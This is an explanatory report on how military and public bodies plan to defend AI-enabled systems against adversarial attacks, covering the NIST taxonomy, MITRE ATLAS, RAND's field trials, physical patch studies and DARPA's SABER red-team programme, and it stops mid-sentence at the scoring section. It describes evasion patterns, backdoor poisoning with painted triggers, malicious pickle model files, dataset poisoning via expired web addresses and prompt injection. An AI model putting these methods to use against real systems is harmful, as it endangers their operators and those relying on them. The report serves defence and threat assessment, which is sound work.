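# How military and public bodies plan to defend AI-enabled systems against adversarial attacks

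## Attacks on AI-enabled systems and what a defence plan must contain

An AI-enabled system has at least one function that depends on a trained model, which is a program that learned its behaviour from examples instead of following rules that a programmer wrote. The system includes the sensors, data, software, hardware and operators as well as the model. Armed forces use such systems to spot vehicles in aerial video and sort intelligence reports. Public bodies use them to check identities, filter email and draft documents. An adversarial attack is a deliberate act that exploits how an AI system learns or processes input, so that it errs, leaks information or follows instructions from someone other than its owner.

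Most of the vocabulary comes from two reference works. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025) is the current edition of a taxonomy kept by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the federal agency for measurement and technical standards. It classifies attacks by the type of AI system, the stage of the system's life at which the attack comes, and the attacker's goal, access and knowledge. *ATLAS* (2026) is a catalogue of attackers' methods from MITRE, a non-profit company that runs research centres for the US government.

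An attacker may want to stop a system from working (an attack on availability), make it give wrong results (integrity) or get secrets out of it (privacy). For generative AI, which produces text, images or other content, Vassilev and colleagues add a fourth goal, misuse, which means getting past the owner's restrictions on the model's output.

### From the camera to the operator

A surveillance drone might carry a camera and a model that draws a box round each vehicle in view and labels it as a truck, tank or ambulance. An operator on the ground watches the labelled video. To build the model, a team gathers aerial images and pays people to mark the vehicles in them. Engineers download an image-recognition model that somebody else has trained on ordinary pictures and train it further on the marked images, a step called fine-tuning. They save the result as a file, bundle it with other software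 and load it onto the drone. Every few months they retrain the model on pictures from recent missions.

The camera is the most exposed part, because the enemy decides much of what it sees. Evasion means altering what a deployed model perceives so that it gives a wrong output. In the laboratory version, the attacker starts with an image *x* that the model *f* labels correctly and looks for the smallest change *δ* that produces a label *t* of the attacker's choosing:

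minimise ‖*δ*‖ subject to *f*(*x* + *δ*) = *t*

An attacker with access to a model's weights can calculate how making each pixel in a picture of a tank slightly lighter or darker would affect the output, then change every pixel in the direction that makes an error more likely. One fast method does this in a single step. Stronger methods take many small steps and bring the total change back within a set limit after each one. A person can still recognise the tank in the altered picture.

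An enemy in the field has to paint, print or build something because they cannot edit pixels, and the pattern must keep working as distance, viewing angle, light and camera change. A detector that searches a whole scene is also harder to fool than a classifier that labels one picture, since the attacker has to beat it in many candidate boxes of different sizes. Researchers have still made physical attacks work. Vassilev and colleagues list printed spectacle frames that defeat face recognition, black and white stickers that make a model misread road signs, and an attack on object detectors. How likely such attacks are in war is disputed, and the US research organisation RAND has examined the question.

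Criminals often use cruder methods. In one study cited in the NIST taxonomy, researchers examined 4,600 samples that a commercial phishing-page detector had marked as uncertain. They found 100 adversarial examples, which attackers had made by cropping, masking or blurring images. The identity-checking service ID.me counted more than 80,000 attempts to fool its checks in the second half of 2020, some of which used masks, deepfakes or pictures of other people. For the drone, this suggests that a planner should worry about tarpaulins and decoys at least as much as about computed patterns.

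Data collection gives attackers a chance to poison a model, which means corrupting its training data or the model itself so that it fails, either in general or when a chosen trigger appears. An attacker who wants general failure can add wrongly labelled images until the model is useless, but the team will probably notice when its test scores collapse. A backdoor, which causes failure only when the trigger appears, is much harder to notice. For example, an attacker could add pictures of tanks that carry a small painted mark, all labelled "truck", so that the model learns to associate the mark with trucks. The model would still recognise unmarked tanks and pass its tests, but it would mistake marked tanks for trucks in the field. Backdoors are the only attacks in the literature that require control of both the training data and the input at the time of use, and an enemy army already controls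 the input because it paints its own vehicles.

An outsider could reach the drone's training data by three routes, two of which MITRE describes. Many organisations hire outside firms to label private images, and an attacker can tamper with the labels there. Large public datasets are often lists of web addresses, and anyone can buy an expired address and put different images behind it. The third route is retraining. *AI Technical Risks Under Operational Conditions* (2023) is a chapter of a study that the National Academies, the main US scientific advisory body, wrote for the US Air Force. It warns that an adversary can use camouflage or deception to shape the images a drone collects, and so shift the next version of the model in the adversary's favour.

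The documented cases of real poisoning support that last worry. They include Microsoft's chatbot Tay, which users corrupted in less than a day in 2016, a campaign of millions of emails against Gmail's spam filter, and doctored ransomware samples submitted to the malware-checking service VirusTotal. All three systems kept learning from material that outsiders supplied. A drone's AI model that is retrained on mission footage has the same weakness, although it is updated less often.

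Developers use other people's work when they train and package a model, which exposes them to supply-chain attacks, in which the attacker corrupts a component before it reaches the victim. A downloaded base model may already contain a backdoor, and researchers have built backdoors that survive later fine-tuning. The saved model file can also carry malicious code. Some formats, including Python's common "pickle" format, store instructions for rebuilding the model along with its numbers, and the computer runs those instructions when it opens the file. An attacker can add instructions that steal data or open a connection to the attacker, and the model may still recognise vehicles perfectly. This attack doesn't depend on machine learning, but model files are a convenient way to deliver it because engineers are used to downloading them from strangers.

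Once the drone is flying, an attacker can try to steal its model. Model extraction means copying a model, or recovering what it learned, by querying it or stealing its files. Against an online service, the attacker sends many inputs, records the answers and trains a copy on them. The copy will not match the original exactly, but it can perform about as well. A military drone offers no public query service, so an attacker seems more likely to steal the files, either from a crashed aircraft or from a network. Extraction is often preparation for another attack, because an attacker with a good copy can use it to design evasion patterns without time pressure.

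Privacy attacks try to learn about a model's training data. In membership inference, the attacker works out whether a given record was in the training set. Models usually make smaller errors on examples they trained on, so the simplest method is to look for an unusually small error, which suggests the record was in the set. Other attacks reconstruct parts of the data or estimate its general properties, such as the share of examples with some sensitive feature. From the drone's model, an enemy might hope to learn which sites the air force had photographed, or which vehicles it had few pictures of, which would be more useful for planning an evasion. Differential privacy, a technique that limits how much any single record can affect the result of training, protects against membership inference and reconstruction but gives no guarantee against model extraction.

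Suppose the operator's ground station, at the end of the pipeline, also has an assistant built on a large language model, which summarises the drone's detections, intercepted messages and web pages. Prompt injection means placing instructions in text or files that a language model reads, so that it follows them instead of its user's. It works because the model receives data and instructions through one channel. Vassilev and colleagues compare this flaw to the one behind SQL injection, a decades-old attack on databases. The attacker may be the user (direct prompt injection) or a third party who plants the text, for example on a web page, and harms an honest user (indirect prompt injection). The attack can do more damage if the assistant is an agent, meaning that it can run tools, send messages or execute code. Existing defences reduce the risk but do not remove it, as the Pentagon's own use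 of such assistants will show.

An attacker can also try to undermine the operator's trust in an AI system. MITRE lists a technique of feeding a model bad inputs over time until its owners lose confidence in it and go back to doing the work by hand. The National Academies found that the effect of adversarial attacks on people and AI working together "has not been well understood".

### What the attacker knows

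An attack is white-box if the attacker has full knowledge of the model and its training data, and black-box if the attacker has little or no knowledge and can at most send queries. Grey-box attacks fall in between, as when the attacker knows the model's design but not its internal numbers. Defenders can use white-box attacks as a worst case, but black-box attacks are closer to what most outsiders could try. Recent black-box attacks often need fewer than 1,000 queries to fool a classifier.

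An attacker with no access to a model can still build a substitute and develop attacks on that, because adversarial examples that fool one model often fool another that does the same task. This matters to a disagreement about how seriously to take the laboratory results. The National Academies judged that attacks which need unimpeded access to a model "are unlikely to be practical" against Air Force systems with their normal protections, but acknowledged in the same chapter that transfer between models may let such attacks succeed anyway. That caveat seems to me to deserve more emphasis in the case of the drone, whose engineers started from a public model.

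Keeping the finished model secret is worthwhile but gives less protection than it appears to, because an enemy can download the same base model and have a fair substitute without stealing anything. Published papers or technical blogs by the drone's developers would help the enemy improve that substitute.

### MITRE ATLAS

MITRE modelled ATLAS (Adversarial Threat Landscape for AI Systems) on ATT&CK, its older catalogue of how intruders behave in ordinary computer networks, and describes the two as complementary. Both divide an attack into tactics (the attacker's successive aims) and techniques (the ways of achieving them). The July 2026 release of ATLAS has 16 tactics. Most, such as reconnaissance and exfiltration, would be familiar to any network defender. Two are specific to AI: gaining some form of access to a model, and preparing an attack on it, for instance by training a substitute model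 or crafting deceptive inputs. *MITRE ATLAS*, from the training company CyberDefenders, counts roughly 101 techniques in the May 2026 release.

A plan that cites MITRE ATLAS should name the release, because the catalogue changes quickly. Cunningham and Dotter (2026), in *MITRE ATLAS Grows through Collaboration with CTID and Industry*, report that a project with 16 companies helped to add more than 45 techniques and sub-techniques and more than 20 case studies, with new coverage of language models and agents. They also report that MITRE now issues a release every month.

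Since September 2025, each technique has also had a grade for the evidence behind it. MITRE's *Updates* (2025) defines a technique as "feasible" if it has worked in a research or academic setting, "demonstrated" if someone has shown it against a realistic system, and "realized" if a real attacker has used it. Malicious code in model files, training-data poisoning and model extraction are graded "realized". Physical countermeasures such as printed patterns and decoys are graded "demonstrated", and membership inference is graded "feasible".

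Evasion is graded as realized, but that entry covers malware detectors and face-recognition logins as well as cameras on drones. A planner can infer from the grade that attackers somewhere have used the technique, but not whether a particular enemy could use it on a particular system.

### What ordinary cyber defence can and cannot do

Engineers cannot fix a model that mistakes a painted tank for a truck by replacing faulty code, as a vendor does when it patches a program, because the weakness lies in what the model learned. They can retrain it with adversarial examples and their correct labels, which makes it more robust but takes computing time and usually reduces its accuracy on normal pictures. Two other approaches offer mathematical guarantees. One averages the model's predictions over many noisy copies of an input, but it guarantees the answer only for some inputs and for changes up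 to a certain size. The other formally proves properties of the network, but it does not scale well to large models.

Many other proposed defences have failed. Vassilev and colleagues report that one pair of researchers got past 10 methods for detecting adversarial examples, and that another team broke 13 published defences by designing attacks for each. Testing is also limited, because nobody can try every possible backdoor trigger. The National Academies found that defences built against known attacks are ineffective against new ones.

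A secure perimeter does not solve the problem either, because the drone's camera has to take in scenes from outside it. Kressel, Perrella and colleagues (2025) add in *SAFE-AI*, a MITRE framework for securing AI-enabled systems, that assessors trained on conventional IT may overlook threats specific to AI.

Still, most of the attacks on the drone require access to an ordinary computer at some point. An attacker must log in to the image store to change labels, or break into a server to copy the model. The National Academies call strong cyber defence the first line against "many (probably most)" adversarial attacks, and recommend that the Air Force apply "zero trust" to all its AI-enabled systems. Under zero trust, the network checks the identity and permissions of every user, device and program at each request, even those already inside it. If a dataset's publisher posts a digital fingerprint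 for each file, engineers can also tell whether anyone has since swapped a picture.

The same chapter even suggests that zero trust covers "much, if not all" of the AI attack surface. That seems too strong, given the chapter's own warnings about camouflage. Authentication can prove that a picture came from the drone's camera, but not that the object in it is what it looks like.

### Attacks on AI and attacks made with AI

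Attackers also use AI as a tool, for example to write malicious code or convincing emails, and the target may then be an ordinary computer with no model in it. MITRE's *Updates* (2026), the notes to the October release of ATT&CK, include an AI-assisted breach of Mexican government infrastructure. Painting a tank to fool a drone, by contrast, is an attack on AI, and the enemy needs no AI to do it. Some attacks are both, such as a deepfake that gets past a face-recognition login. Plans should distinguish the two because they require different defences. Better network security addresses much of the threat from attacks made with AI, while attacks on AI also require work on data, models and the people who rely on them.

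### The tasks of a plan

No safeguard stops every attack, so an institution must decide in advance what to protect, how much risk to accept and what to do when an attack succeeds. For the drone, this involves eight tasks.

1. Assess the threat. A threat assessment is a judgement of who might attack a system, with what access and skill, how likely success is and what harm would follow. An enemy with paint and an enemy with a spy in the labelling firm call for different plans.
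2. Choose safeguards. Planners usually pick security controls, which are specified safeguards from a catalogue, such as an integrity check or an access rule. Kressel and colleagues divide a system into environment, platform, model and data, and ask that planners address each risk in at least one of the four.
3. Test. A red team, people with authority to attack a system in order to find its weaknesses before an enemy does, can try decoys and doctored data on the drone. A clean result shows only that this team, with its time and tools, found nothing.
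4. Assign responsibility. Some residual risk always remains after the safeguards are in place. An authorising official must accept it and permit the drone to operate, or refuse. That person needs advice from people who understand AI, and Kressel and colleagues would have organisations name such experts at the outset.
5. Train staff. Operators should know that the labels on their screen can be wrong on purpose, and engineers should know why they must not open a model file from an unknown source.
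6. Monitor. Software can watch for results outside expected limits. The National Academies suggest testing the monitor itself, by staging a backdoor attack and seeing whether the alarm goes off. A monitor of this kind will catch a general decline more easily than one missed tank.
7. Report. If one unit meets a new kind of decoy, other units with the same model need to hear of it quickly, as does whoever maintains the model.
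8. Recover. The team needs a clean earlier version of the model and of its data, a way to trace which training examples did the damage, and a procedure for flying the mission without the model in the meantime.

RAND's assessment of attacks that hide objects from military AI covers the first task, and SABER, a red-team programme run by the US defence research agency DARPA, covers testing. The Pentagon's guide, NIST's control overlays and joint government guidance on training data cover the choice of safeguards. GenAI.mil, which gives US military staff AI assistants and agents, is an example of safeguards in daily use. The US defence act for fiscal year 2026, the Pentagon's arrangements for staff and incidents, and British and European Union rules cover responsibility, training, monitoring, reporting and recovery.

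## RAND's assessment of attacks that hide objects from military AI

In the RAND study *Operational Feasibility of Adversarial Attacks Against Artificial Intelligence*, Zhang, Hartnett and colleagues (2022) examined whether an enemy could carry out such attacks in a war. They concluded that attacks meant to hide objects pose less risk to the Pentagon than the thousands of academic papers on adversarial attacks published between 2013 and 2020 imply. An attacker would need to know a lot about the target system and would struggle to place a pattern of a useful size in view of its sensors. Cheaper methods often work better.

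In the study's scenario, US forces search for one valuable enemy object using cameras, imaging radar, and intercepted voice communications. Analysts can look at only a small share of the material, so AI systems sort it and people check whatever the systems flag. The enemy tries to keep the AI from flagging anything. Zhang and colleagues left decoys for later work, partly because their sponsor preferred it. They also left out attacks that require breaking into US networks. Their conclusion therefore applies only to hiding things from sensors.

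### The RAND experiments

To find out how much an attacker needs to know, the team trained a small image classifier on CIFAR-10, a public collection of about 60,000 tiny pictures. It labelled 73% of clean test pictures correctly. An attacker with a perfect copy of the model cut accuracy to 8%. An attacker who had neither the training data nor the model's design, and built a substitute model instead, cut it to 18%. The team acknowledged that CIFAR-10 is very uniform, which may have made the substitute unusually good. Even so, the result fits poorly with the study's emphasis on how much attackers need to know, because accuracy was only 10 percentage points higher when the attacker lacked the data and design.

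The field trial supports RAND's conclusion better. The team drove a Jeep around a remote desert property while a drone filmed it from heights of up to 400 feet (about 120 metres), with printed patterns on the vehicle or on the ground along its route. They tested three object detectors and gave the attacker full knowledge of each. Pasting the patterns digitally into aerial images reduced detection to nearly zero. With the real Jeep, the patterns disrupted detection at 100 feet, for example by making a detector report two objects instead of one. Above roughly that height, the patterns stopped working because the camera could no longer resolve them.

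Simple geometry explains the limit. If an image is *N* pixels wide and the lens takes in an angle *θ*, a pattern of width *w* at distance *d* covers about this many pixels:

*n* = *N* × *w* / (2*d* × tan(*θ*/2))

Assuming a 70-degree lens and an image 1,920 pixels wide, a one-metre pattern covers about 45 pixels at 100 feet and 11 at 400 feet. For aircraft many kilometres away, Zhang and colleagues estimated that an enemy would need patterns at least the size of football fields. A zoom lens restores the lost pixels, so the 100-foot limit applies only to that camera and those patterns.

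The team also argued that a moving vehicle could not stay hidden. At 30 frames a second, a pattern that works 99% of the time fails about once every 3.3 seconds (0.01 × 30 = 0.3 frames a second), which is frequent enough to track a vehicle. The argument assumes that errors in different frames are independent. But neighbouring frames are nearly identical, so a detector that misses the vehicle in one will probably miss it in the next. The sightings would then come in clusters with longer gaps between them.

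The team simulated corner reflectors, cheap metal shapes that appear as bright spots in radar images. Placing one on each vehicle cut the detector's score for finding and naming vehicles from 57% to 32%. Retraining brought it back to 56%, and the bright spots would attract an analyst's attention anyway. An enemy with a suitable transmitter might add false objects to the radar image, but these would also deceive people, so the enemy would have little reason to target only the AI.

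The voice experiment was RAND's clearest example of a simple method working better than a sophisticated one. The system's accuracy at identifying speakers fell from 82% to 70% under a computed attack, to 56% when the team added static and to 32% when they lowered the sampling rate. The comparison put the computed attack at a disadvantage, though, because its inventors had designed it to fool transcription software, not speaker identification. Zhang and colleagues also mentioned a newer attack, FAKEBOB, which required no knowledge of the target system's inner workings and worked over the air in 70–100% of tests, mostly in quiet rooms. They thought attacks on audio could be approaching practical use.

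RAND's main defence is to combine sensors, because a printed pattern doesn't affect radar. A majority vote among the sensors may not be enough. In 2018 an Uber test car killed a pedestrian after two of its three sensor systems failed to detect her correctly, and the software discarded its record of her movements each time it reclassified her. Zhang and colleagues recommend software that keeps a running history of every object, even when its label changes.

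### Physical experiments since 2022

*Digital-to-Physical Transfer of Adversarial Patches for Aerial Vehicle Detection* (Woo and Lee, 2026) reports results from about 40 and 60 metres up, both above RAND's 100-foot limit. The attacker knew the detector, an older model called YOLOv3, and either put a printed sheet of about 1.2 by 0.8 metres on a car's roof or laid strips on the ground around it. The detector's average confidence that an object was there fell to between 20% and 75% of normal. These measurements may be no newer than RAND's, because the table containing them cites a 2022 paper. Average confidence also doesn't measure how often the detector missed a car.

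The same paper used a random patch as a control. In digital tests, the optimised roof patch cut the detector's accuracy score from 56% to 6%, while the random patch cut it to 20%. The gap in loss of confidence was much wider, at 73% for the optimised patch and 29% for the random one. Covering the roof with almost anything seems to account for much of the drop in accuracy, which fits RAND's view of cheap deception.

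*AdvTiles* (2026), however, reports that a printed outfit hid people from a detector more than 90% of the time from most viewing angles, while ordinary camouflage clothing had almost no effect.

Many of the vehicle experiments use model cars. *Towards Universal Physical Adversarial Attacks via a Joint Multi-Objective and Multi-Model Optimization* (2026) reports success rates of 66%, 73% and 71% against three groups of detectors, but the vehicle was a 1:18 scale model and the rates were lower than in simulation. *Physical Adversarial Camouflage through Gradient Calibration and Regularization* (2025) used 1:24 models for its "real-world tests". The 100% success rate in *In-the-Wild Camouflage Attack on Vehicle Detectors through Controllable Image Editing* (2026) comes from a 3D-printed car in front of projected photographs, with too few images for the usual accuracy measure. These results show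 that patterns can still work after being printed and photographed, but they provide little evidence of how well the patterns would work with mud, haze or a camera several kilometres away.

The most realistic of the recent experiments concerns drones that follow a person. Such a drone's tracking model draws a box around the target, and the drone keeps its distance by holding that box at a constant size. In *FlyTrap*, Xie, Fakih and colleagues (2025) printed an umbrella that makes the model draw a smaller box, so the drone moves closer. When the team knew the model, every trial of their best design ended with the drone within half a metre of the target, although a person carried the drone by hand for safety. The umbrella lets the target catch or crash the drone rather than hide from it.

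Xie and colleagues also made the false boxes consistent from frame to frame. A defence that checks for implausible movement caught 61% of their earlier attacks but only 3% of the consistent ones. RAND's 3.3-second estimate does not account for errors that persist in this way.

Attacks designed for one model vary in how well they work on others. The umbrella's average score in digital tests was 54% on the model it was designed for and 4% on others, or 13% for a simpler pattern that looked like a standing person. Umbrellas still affected all three commercial drones that the team tested without knowing which AI models they used. In one set of tests in *VFACamou* (2026), a single method's success ranged from 40% to 96% across eight detectors. *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition* (2024) found that published attacks worked 100% of the time against some functions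 of commercial systems but much less often than expected overall. One likely reason for the lower overall success rate is that these systems store signs they have already detected.

### The case for more concern

An enemy on contested ground can choose where to park its vehicles, spend weeks painting them, and fly its own drone overhead to check the result. It may also have the AI model it is trying to fool. *Adversarial AI Concerns in Air Warfare Platforms* (Singh, 2025) cites RAND's conclusion but warns against complacency. Singh, a retired Indian air marshal, points out that armed forces expect to lose some aircraft and drones to the enemy, along with the models on board. Singh would therefore protect models like sensitive hardware, with a way to destroy them on command. Military systems also share training data because it is expensive to make, so one theft could expose several systems.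 The arguments about lost models and shared data both come from Marcus Comiter's 2019 report for the Belfer Center at Harvard.

The National Academies shared some of RAND's doubts, but wanted the Air Force to study an enemy that relies on camouflage and concealment without breaking into Air Force networks. They also suggested considering "battle reserve" models. In RAND's earlier test of a version of this idea, three models each trained on a third of the data kept only 10–12% accuracy under attack by an outsider, compared with 18% for one model trained on all the data.

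Other military writing relies more on argument than measurement. Shaza Arif, in a December 2025 article for The Forge, an Australian defence site, warns of friendly fire and accidental escalation, and adds that doctored data can corrupt systems that combine several sensors. Small Wars Journal (2026) calls Chinese military work on such attacks "plausibly underway", an inference from the close ties between China's civilian and military research.

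Kunertova (2026) reports in *How NATO can integrate AI to prevail in future algorithmic warfare* that experts thought an enemy would most likely attack military AI by blinding sensors, confusing algorithms with misinformation, damaging undersea cables and spying on suppliers. The list does not include computed patterns, which is consistent with RAND's argument, but spying on a supplier is one way for an enemy to get the model.

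### Where the two sides disagree

Access to the model matters less to this dispute than both sides suggest. RAND gave its attacker full access in the desert, and the patterns still failed above 100 feet. In the laboratory, where the attacker could change every pixel, an attacker without access did almost as well as one with it. Distance seems to be the deciding factor. Kunertova notes that drones are becoming able to recognise targets during their final approach, which brings them within the range at which RAND's patterns worked. The RAND trial is therefore reassuring about high-altitude surveillance, but much less so about drones that fly close to their targets.

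Transfer matters most to an attacker who gets only one attempt. An attacker with a captured drone can try twenty patterns on it and keep the best, so a low average transfer score is only limited evidence that the defender is safe.

There is little evidence to settle the dispute over cost, because RAND did not price the alternatives. Branches and nets are certainly cheap. *Domain shift-robust object detection with GenAI image editing* (2026) includes photographs of seven types of military vehicle covered with foliage and netting. The vehicles were still clearly visible at close range, but the details that distinguish one type from another were obscured. That may be enough for an enemy who wants a howitzer to pass for something less important. Computed patterns may also become easier to use. *Structured Adversarial Camouflage via Voronoi Diagrams* (2026) describes patterns that resemble ordinary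 camouflage, but it explicitly does not claim that they work physically. According to *Surveying the Operational Cybersecurity and Supply Chain Threat Landscape* (2025), if the attacker is already inside the network, tampering with the AI's files or software is often more practical than using any pattern.

Zhang and colleagues argue in their RAND assessment that an attack works only once if the defender notices it, because engineers can retrain the model on that example. One use may still be enough for an enemy hiding a missile launcher before a single strike. They also concede that attacks that hide objects are hard to notice and that the time to discovery depends partly on luck. They estimate that developing a countermeasure would take days to weeks after discovery.

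### A simple threat assessment

Zhang and colleagues recommend that an assessor ask whether the enemy wants to interfere with a mission, what it could plausibly do, what that would cost it, and what countermeasures would cost the defender. For an enemy that does want to interfere, a short formula covers the next two questions:

net gain = (chance of access × chance of success given access × harm) − attacker's cost

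"Access" means having what the attack requires. A printed pattern requires the model or a close copy, a decoy requires a place in the camera's view, and poisoning requires a way into the training data. The formula treats harm to the defender as gain to the attacker, which is roughly true in war. All the numbers below are invented, on a scale where failing to see one tank counts as 100 units of harm to the defender.

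| Attack | Access | Success given access | Harm | Expected harm | Attacker's cost | Net gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Printed pattern | 0.2 | 0.3 | 100 | 6 | 3 | 3 |
| Decoy | 1.0 | 0.4 | 40 | 16 | 6 | 10 |
| Poisoned data | 0.05 | 0.5 | 800 | 20 | 14 | 6 |
| Printed pattern after the model leaks | 1.0 | 0.3 | 100 | 30 | 3 | 27 |

A decoy does less harm than a hidden tank because it only wastes a missile or an analyst's time. Poisoning the training data does more harm because it affects every drone that uses the model. Before the model leaks, a rational enemy would choose the decoy, although poisoning has the highest expected harm. After a leak, the printed pattern moves from last place to first. Poisoning becomes no easier, because the leak does not help the enemy reach the training data. Decoys may become slightly more effective because the enemy can test them on the stolen model.

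The leak matters only if the pattern works in the field. An enemy that has the model gains more from the pattern than from the decoy when the pattern's chance of success is above 13%. If the camera flies so high that this chance falls to 2%, the expected harm is 2, less than the cost of 3, so the pattern isn't worth using even with a perfect copy of the model. Adding a radar could have a similar effect: if it cut the pattern's chance of success to 5%, the enemy's net gain after a leak would fall from 27 to 2.

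The table also treats a pattern as useless without the model, which is inconsistent with the transfer results. Suppose an enemy who fails to get the model designs a pattern on a public substitute, and it works 10% of the time. This adds 0.8 × 0.1 × 100 = 8 to the expected harm and raises the pattern's net gain before any leak to 11, slightly above the decoy's. A modest change in the assumed transfer rate can therefore change the ranking.

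An assessor should therefore use ranges instead of single figures. If the chance of access to the training data is somewhere between 2% and 15%, the net gain from poisoning is between −6 and 46, so poisoning could rank first or last. In this example, the assessor would learn more by finding out who handles the training data than by refining the estimate for decoys.

### What the scarcity of confirmed cases can show

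Publicly confirmed cases of such attacks in battle seem to be scarce, but that alone does not justify setting the chance of success near zero. How strong this evidence is depends on how likely an attack would be to become public. Suppose an assessor starts with a 30% belief that an enemy is using some attack. If the public would hear of it only 20% of the time, the lack of reports lowers that belief to 0.3 × 0.8 / (0.3 × 0.8 + 0.7), or about 26%. If the figure were 80%, the belief would fall to about 8%.

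Some attacks are likely to go unreported. A successful hiding attack leaves the defender with nothing to report, and Kunertova warns that interference with complex AI systems can be hard to tell from an ordinary malfunction. Armed forces also have motives to keep their failures secret. Methods for recording cases are immature too, and Alhajjar, Romanosky and colleagues (2026), in *A Structured Approach to Identifying and Characterizing AI Vulnerabilities*, still call for clear standards for classifying weaknesses specific to AI.

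Anyone with a drone can photograph a large painted pattern, so the absence of reports is better evidence that such patterns are not yet common than that model theft or data poisoning is uncommon. It does not show whether a pattern would work against a particular system. To find that out, the defender has to test the system in realistic conditions, which is the purpose of DARPA's SABER programme.

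## DARPA's SABER programme: testing battlefield AI with a red team

DARPA launched SABER in March 2025 with a call for proposals, *Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER)* (2025). The programme pays companies to build tools for attacking AI-enabled systems. A red team led by government staff then uses the tools outdoors, first against a self-driving ground vehicle and later against a drone. The known contracts began in February 2026. As of early December 2026, no results are public.

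### The gap DARPA identified

Most published attacks assume that the attacker can read the model's weights and control its input exactly. DARPA concluded that such experiments give an upper limit on the damage, and that nobody knew how close an enemy could come to that limit in the field. In RAND's desert trial, for example, patterns that worked digitally failed above about 100 feet.

In slides for prospective bidders, the programme's manager, army lieutenant colonel Nathaniel Bastian, said the Pentagon lacked the technology, processes, places and people for AI red teaming (Bastian, 2025). He said red teams had no adequate tools for attacking AI in the field, no tested procedures for combining attacks, and no range on which to try physical and digital attacks together. No Pentagon organisation had proper guidelines for certifying, accrediting and employing an AI red team.

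Testing of ordinary cyber security is much further along than testing of AI. The Pentagon does it in six phases, from working out the system's security requirements to an adversarial assessment, in which testers behave like the enemy. Bastian judged that AI testing had only rough versions of the first three phases. Testers could imagine how someone might reach a model and look for weaknesses in isolation, but nobody attacked the whole system.

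Part of the difficulty is finding people skilled in both hacking and attacks on machine learning. *AI Integrity* (2026), which proposes government red-team exercises at AI companies, notes that cyber red teams typically lack expertise in attacks on machine learning, while specialists in those attacks may lack the tradecraft of a state's hackers. SABER aims to broaden AI red teaming much as cyber red teaming broadened after 2001, when, according to *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (2025), it moved from isolated break-in tests to assessments that also covered physical security and the manipulation of staff.

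DARPA had already funded years of laboratory work on the problem. Its GARD programme (Guaranteeing AI Robustness Against Deception), which it announced in 2019, was mainly about defence. Researchers worked on the theory of robust models and tested defences in Armory, a software testbed that runs the same attacks against different defences so that their scores can be compared. The programme also supported the Adversarial Robustness Toolbox, a public library of attacks and defences that began at IBM.

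A testbed like Armory can repeat an attack thousands of times and change one condition at a time, which nobody can do with a real vehicle in the field. But it feeds the altered image directly to the model, so it doesn't test whether an attacker could get the image there. SABER includes that step but runs far fewer trials. Its aim also differs. DARPA's *Frequently Asked Questions* (2025) for bidders states that SABER "is not interested in defense" and that provable guarantees may matter less than operational effectiveness.

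### Which attacks count

SABER's hypothesis is that a red team will assess battlefield AI better if it can combine four kinds of technique: physical (printed patterns, decoys), adversarial AI (computed inputs, poisoned data), cyber (breaking into computers) and electronic warfare (using emissions to jam or mislead sensors). Bastian's slides mark eight places in a system's pipeline where an attacker could use these techniques, from the scenery in front of the camera to the database of training images and the finished model. In SIGNAL Media's *DOD Agency Propelling the Evolution of AI Red Teaming*, Bastian complains that earlier work was "overly focused on the model".

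DARPA calls a sequence of such steps an AI kill chain. A red team attacking the surveillance drone described earlier might break into a server, copy the model, use the copy to design a pattern and then paint the pattern on a tank. If, to use invented numbers, the break-in works 50% of the time, the design step 60% and the painted pattern 40%, the whole chain succeeds in 0.5 × 0.6 × 0.4 = 12% of attempts. A laboratory that tested only the pattern would report a 40% success rate.

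Laboratory figures can also understate the danger, because an enemy can try more than one attack chain. If three independent chains each work 12% of the time, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.88³, or about 32%.

An attack is in scope if it makes an AI component fail, regardless of the method. This roughly matches the distinction between attacks on AI and attacks made with AI. The examples below come from DARPA's call, its answers to bidders and Bastian's slides.

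| Attack | In scope? |
|---|---|
| Breaking into the vehicle's computer to copy the model, then using the copy to design a better attack | Yes |
| Changing model weights or sensor input so that the vehicle steers wrongly | Yes |
| Entering the store of training images to poison it | Yes |
| Taking over the steering without touching the AI | No |
| Hacking the owners' command-and-control systems | No |
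| Using AI to speed up an ordinary cyber attack | No |
| Attacking a language model or other generative AI | No |

The programme leaves out generative AI and concentrates on discriminative models, which interpret data, for example by labelling objects in camera images. DARPA expects these to be more common than generative models in military systems soon. Bastian told SIGNAL Media that companies were already testing language models but neglecting battlefield uses of older kinds of machine learning.

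These limits help DARPA isolate the risk from AI, but they also mean that SABER cannot establish whether AI is the weakest part of a vehicle. If an enemy could take over the steering for less money, as RAND's findings about cheap methods suggest, an elaborate attack on the vehicle's vision would matter less to a commander.

### The teams and the exercises

Three groups take part. Research companies develop attack tools, and one of them combines all the tools into a single kit. Existing DARPA and government research teams, which own the AI-enabled systems, provide the vehicle and the drone. A government team, which may include staff from national laboratories and research centres, carries out the attacks with the companies' help.

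The government team also designs and evaluates the exercises, so the attackers help grade their own work. A separate evaluator would make the scores more credible, particularly because the companies must show that the scores rise.

Under DARPA's call, the red team will start without passwords, pre-installed backdoors or model weights. But the answers to bidders, dated 31 March 2025, list white-box, grey-box, black-box and "hidden-box" access, the last of which apparently means no direct access to the model. The two documents are hard to reconcile unless some runs are exceptions to the rule. Varying the access would be useful for threat assessment, because comparing runs with and without the weights would help to measure how much an attacker gains by stealing the model.

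In the first exercise, the red team must slow a self-driving ground vehicle as it crosses rough country to a destination. The vehicle will probably have ordinary and thermal cameras, satellite positioning, radar and lidar, which measures distance with laser light. Bidders asked whether defeating one sensor would be enough, and DARPA answered that the red team would have to consider several. The exercise should therefore test RAND's main recommendation, to combine sensors.

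In the second exercise, the red team tries to make a small helicopter-type drone fail at missions such as reconnaissance or a strike. The drone has fewer sensors, probably only ordinary and thermal cameras. It also moves in three dimensions, so its path is harder for the attackers to predict than a ground vehicle's.

Each exercise lasts nine months and has four experiments of about a week, in months 1, 3, 6 and 9. In month 1 the government team uses existing tools to set a baseline. It then adds the companies' new tools, and DARPA expects the red team to score 10%, 20% and 40% above the baseline in the three later experiments. The programme takes 24 months, including four months of preparation at the start and two months to finish. DARPA told bidders to budget for four trips to Seattle and four to West Point, New York.

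The exercises include equipment for retraining the models, so the red team can try to poison the training data. One bidder asked for a guarantee that the models' owners would train on the poisoned data, and DARPA declined to give one. The lack of a guarantee is realistic, because an enemy who plants corrupted images in a database can't be sure that anyone will use them.

### How DARPA scores an attack

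The score, which DARPA calls AI red team effectiveness, is

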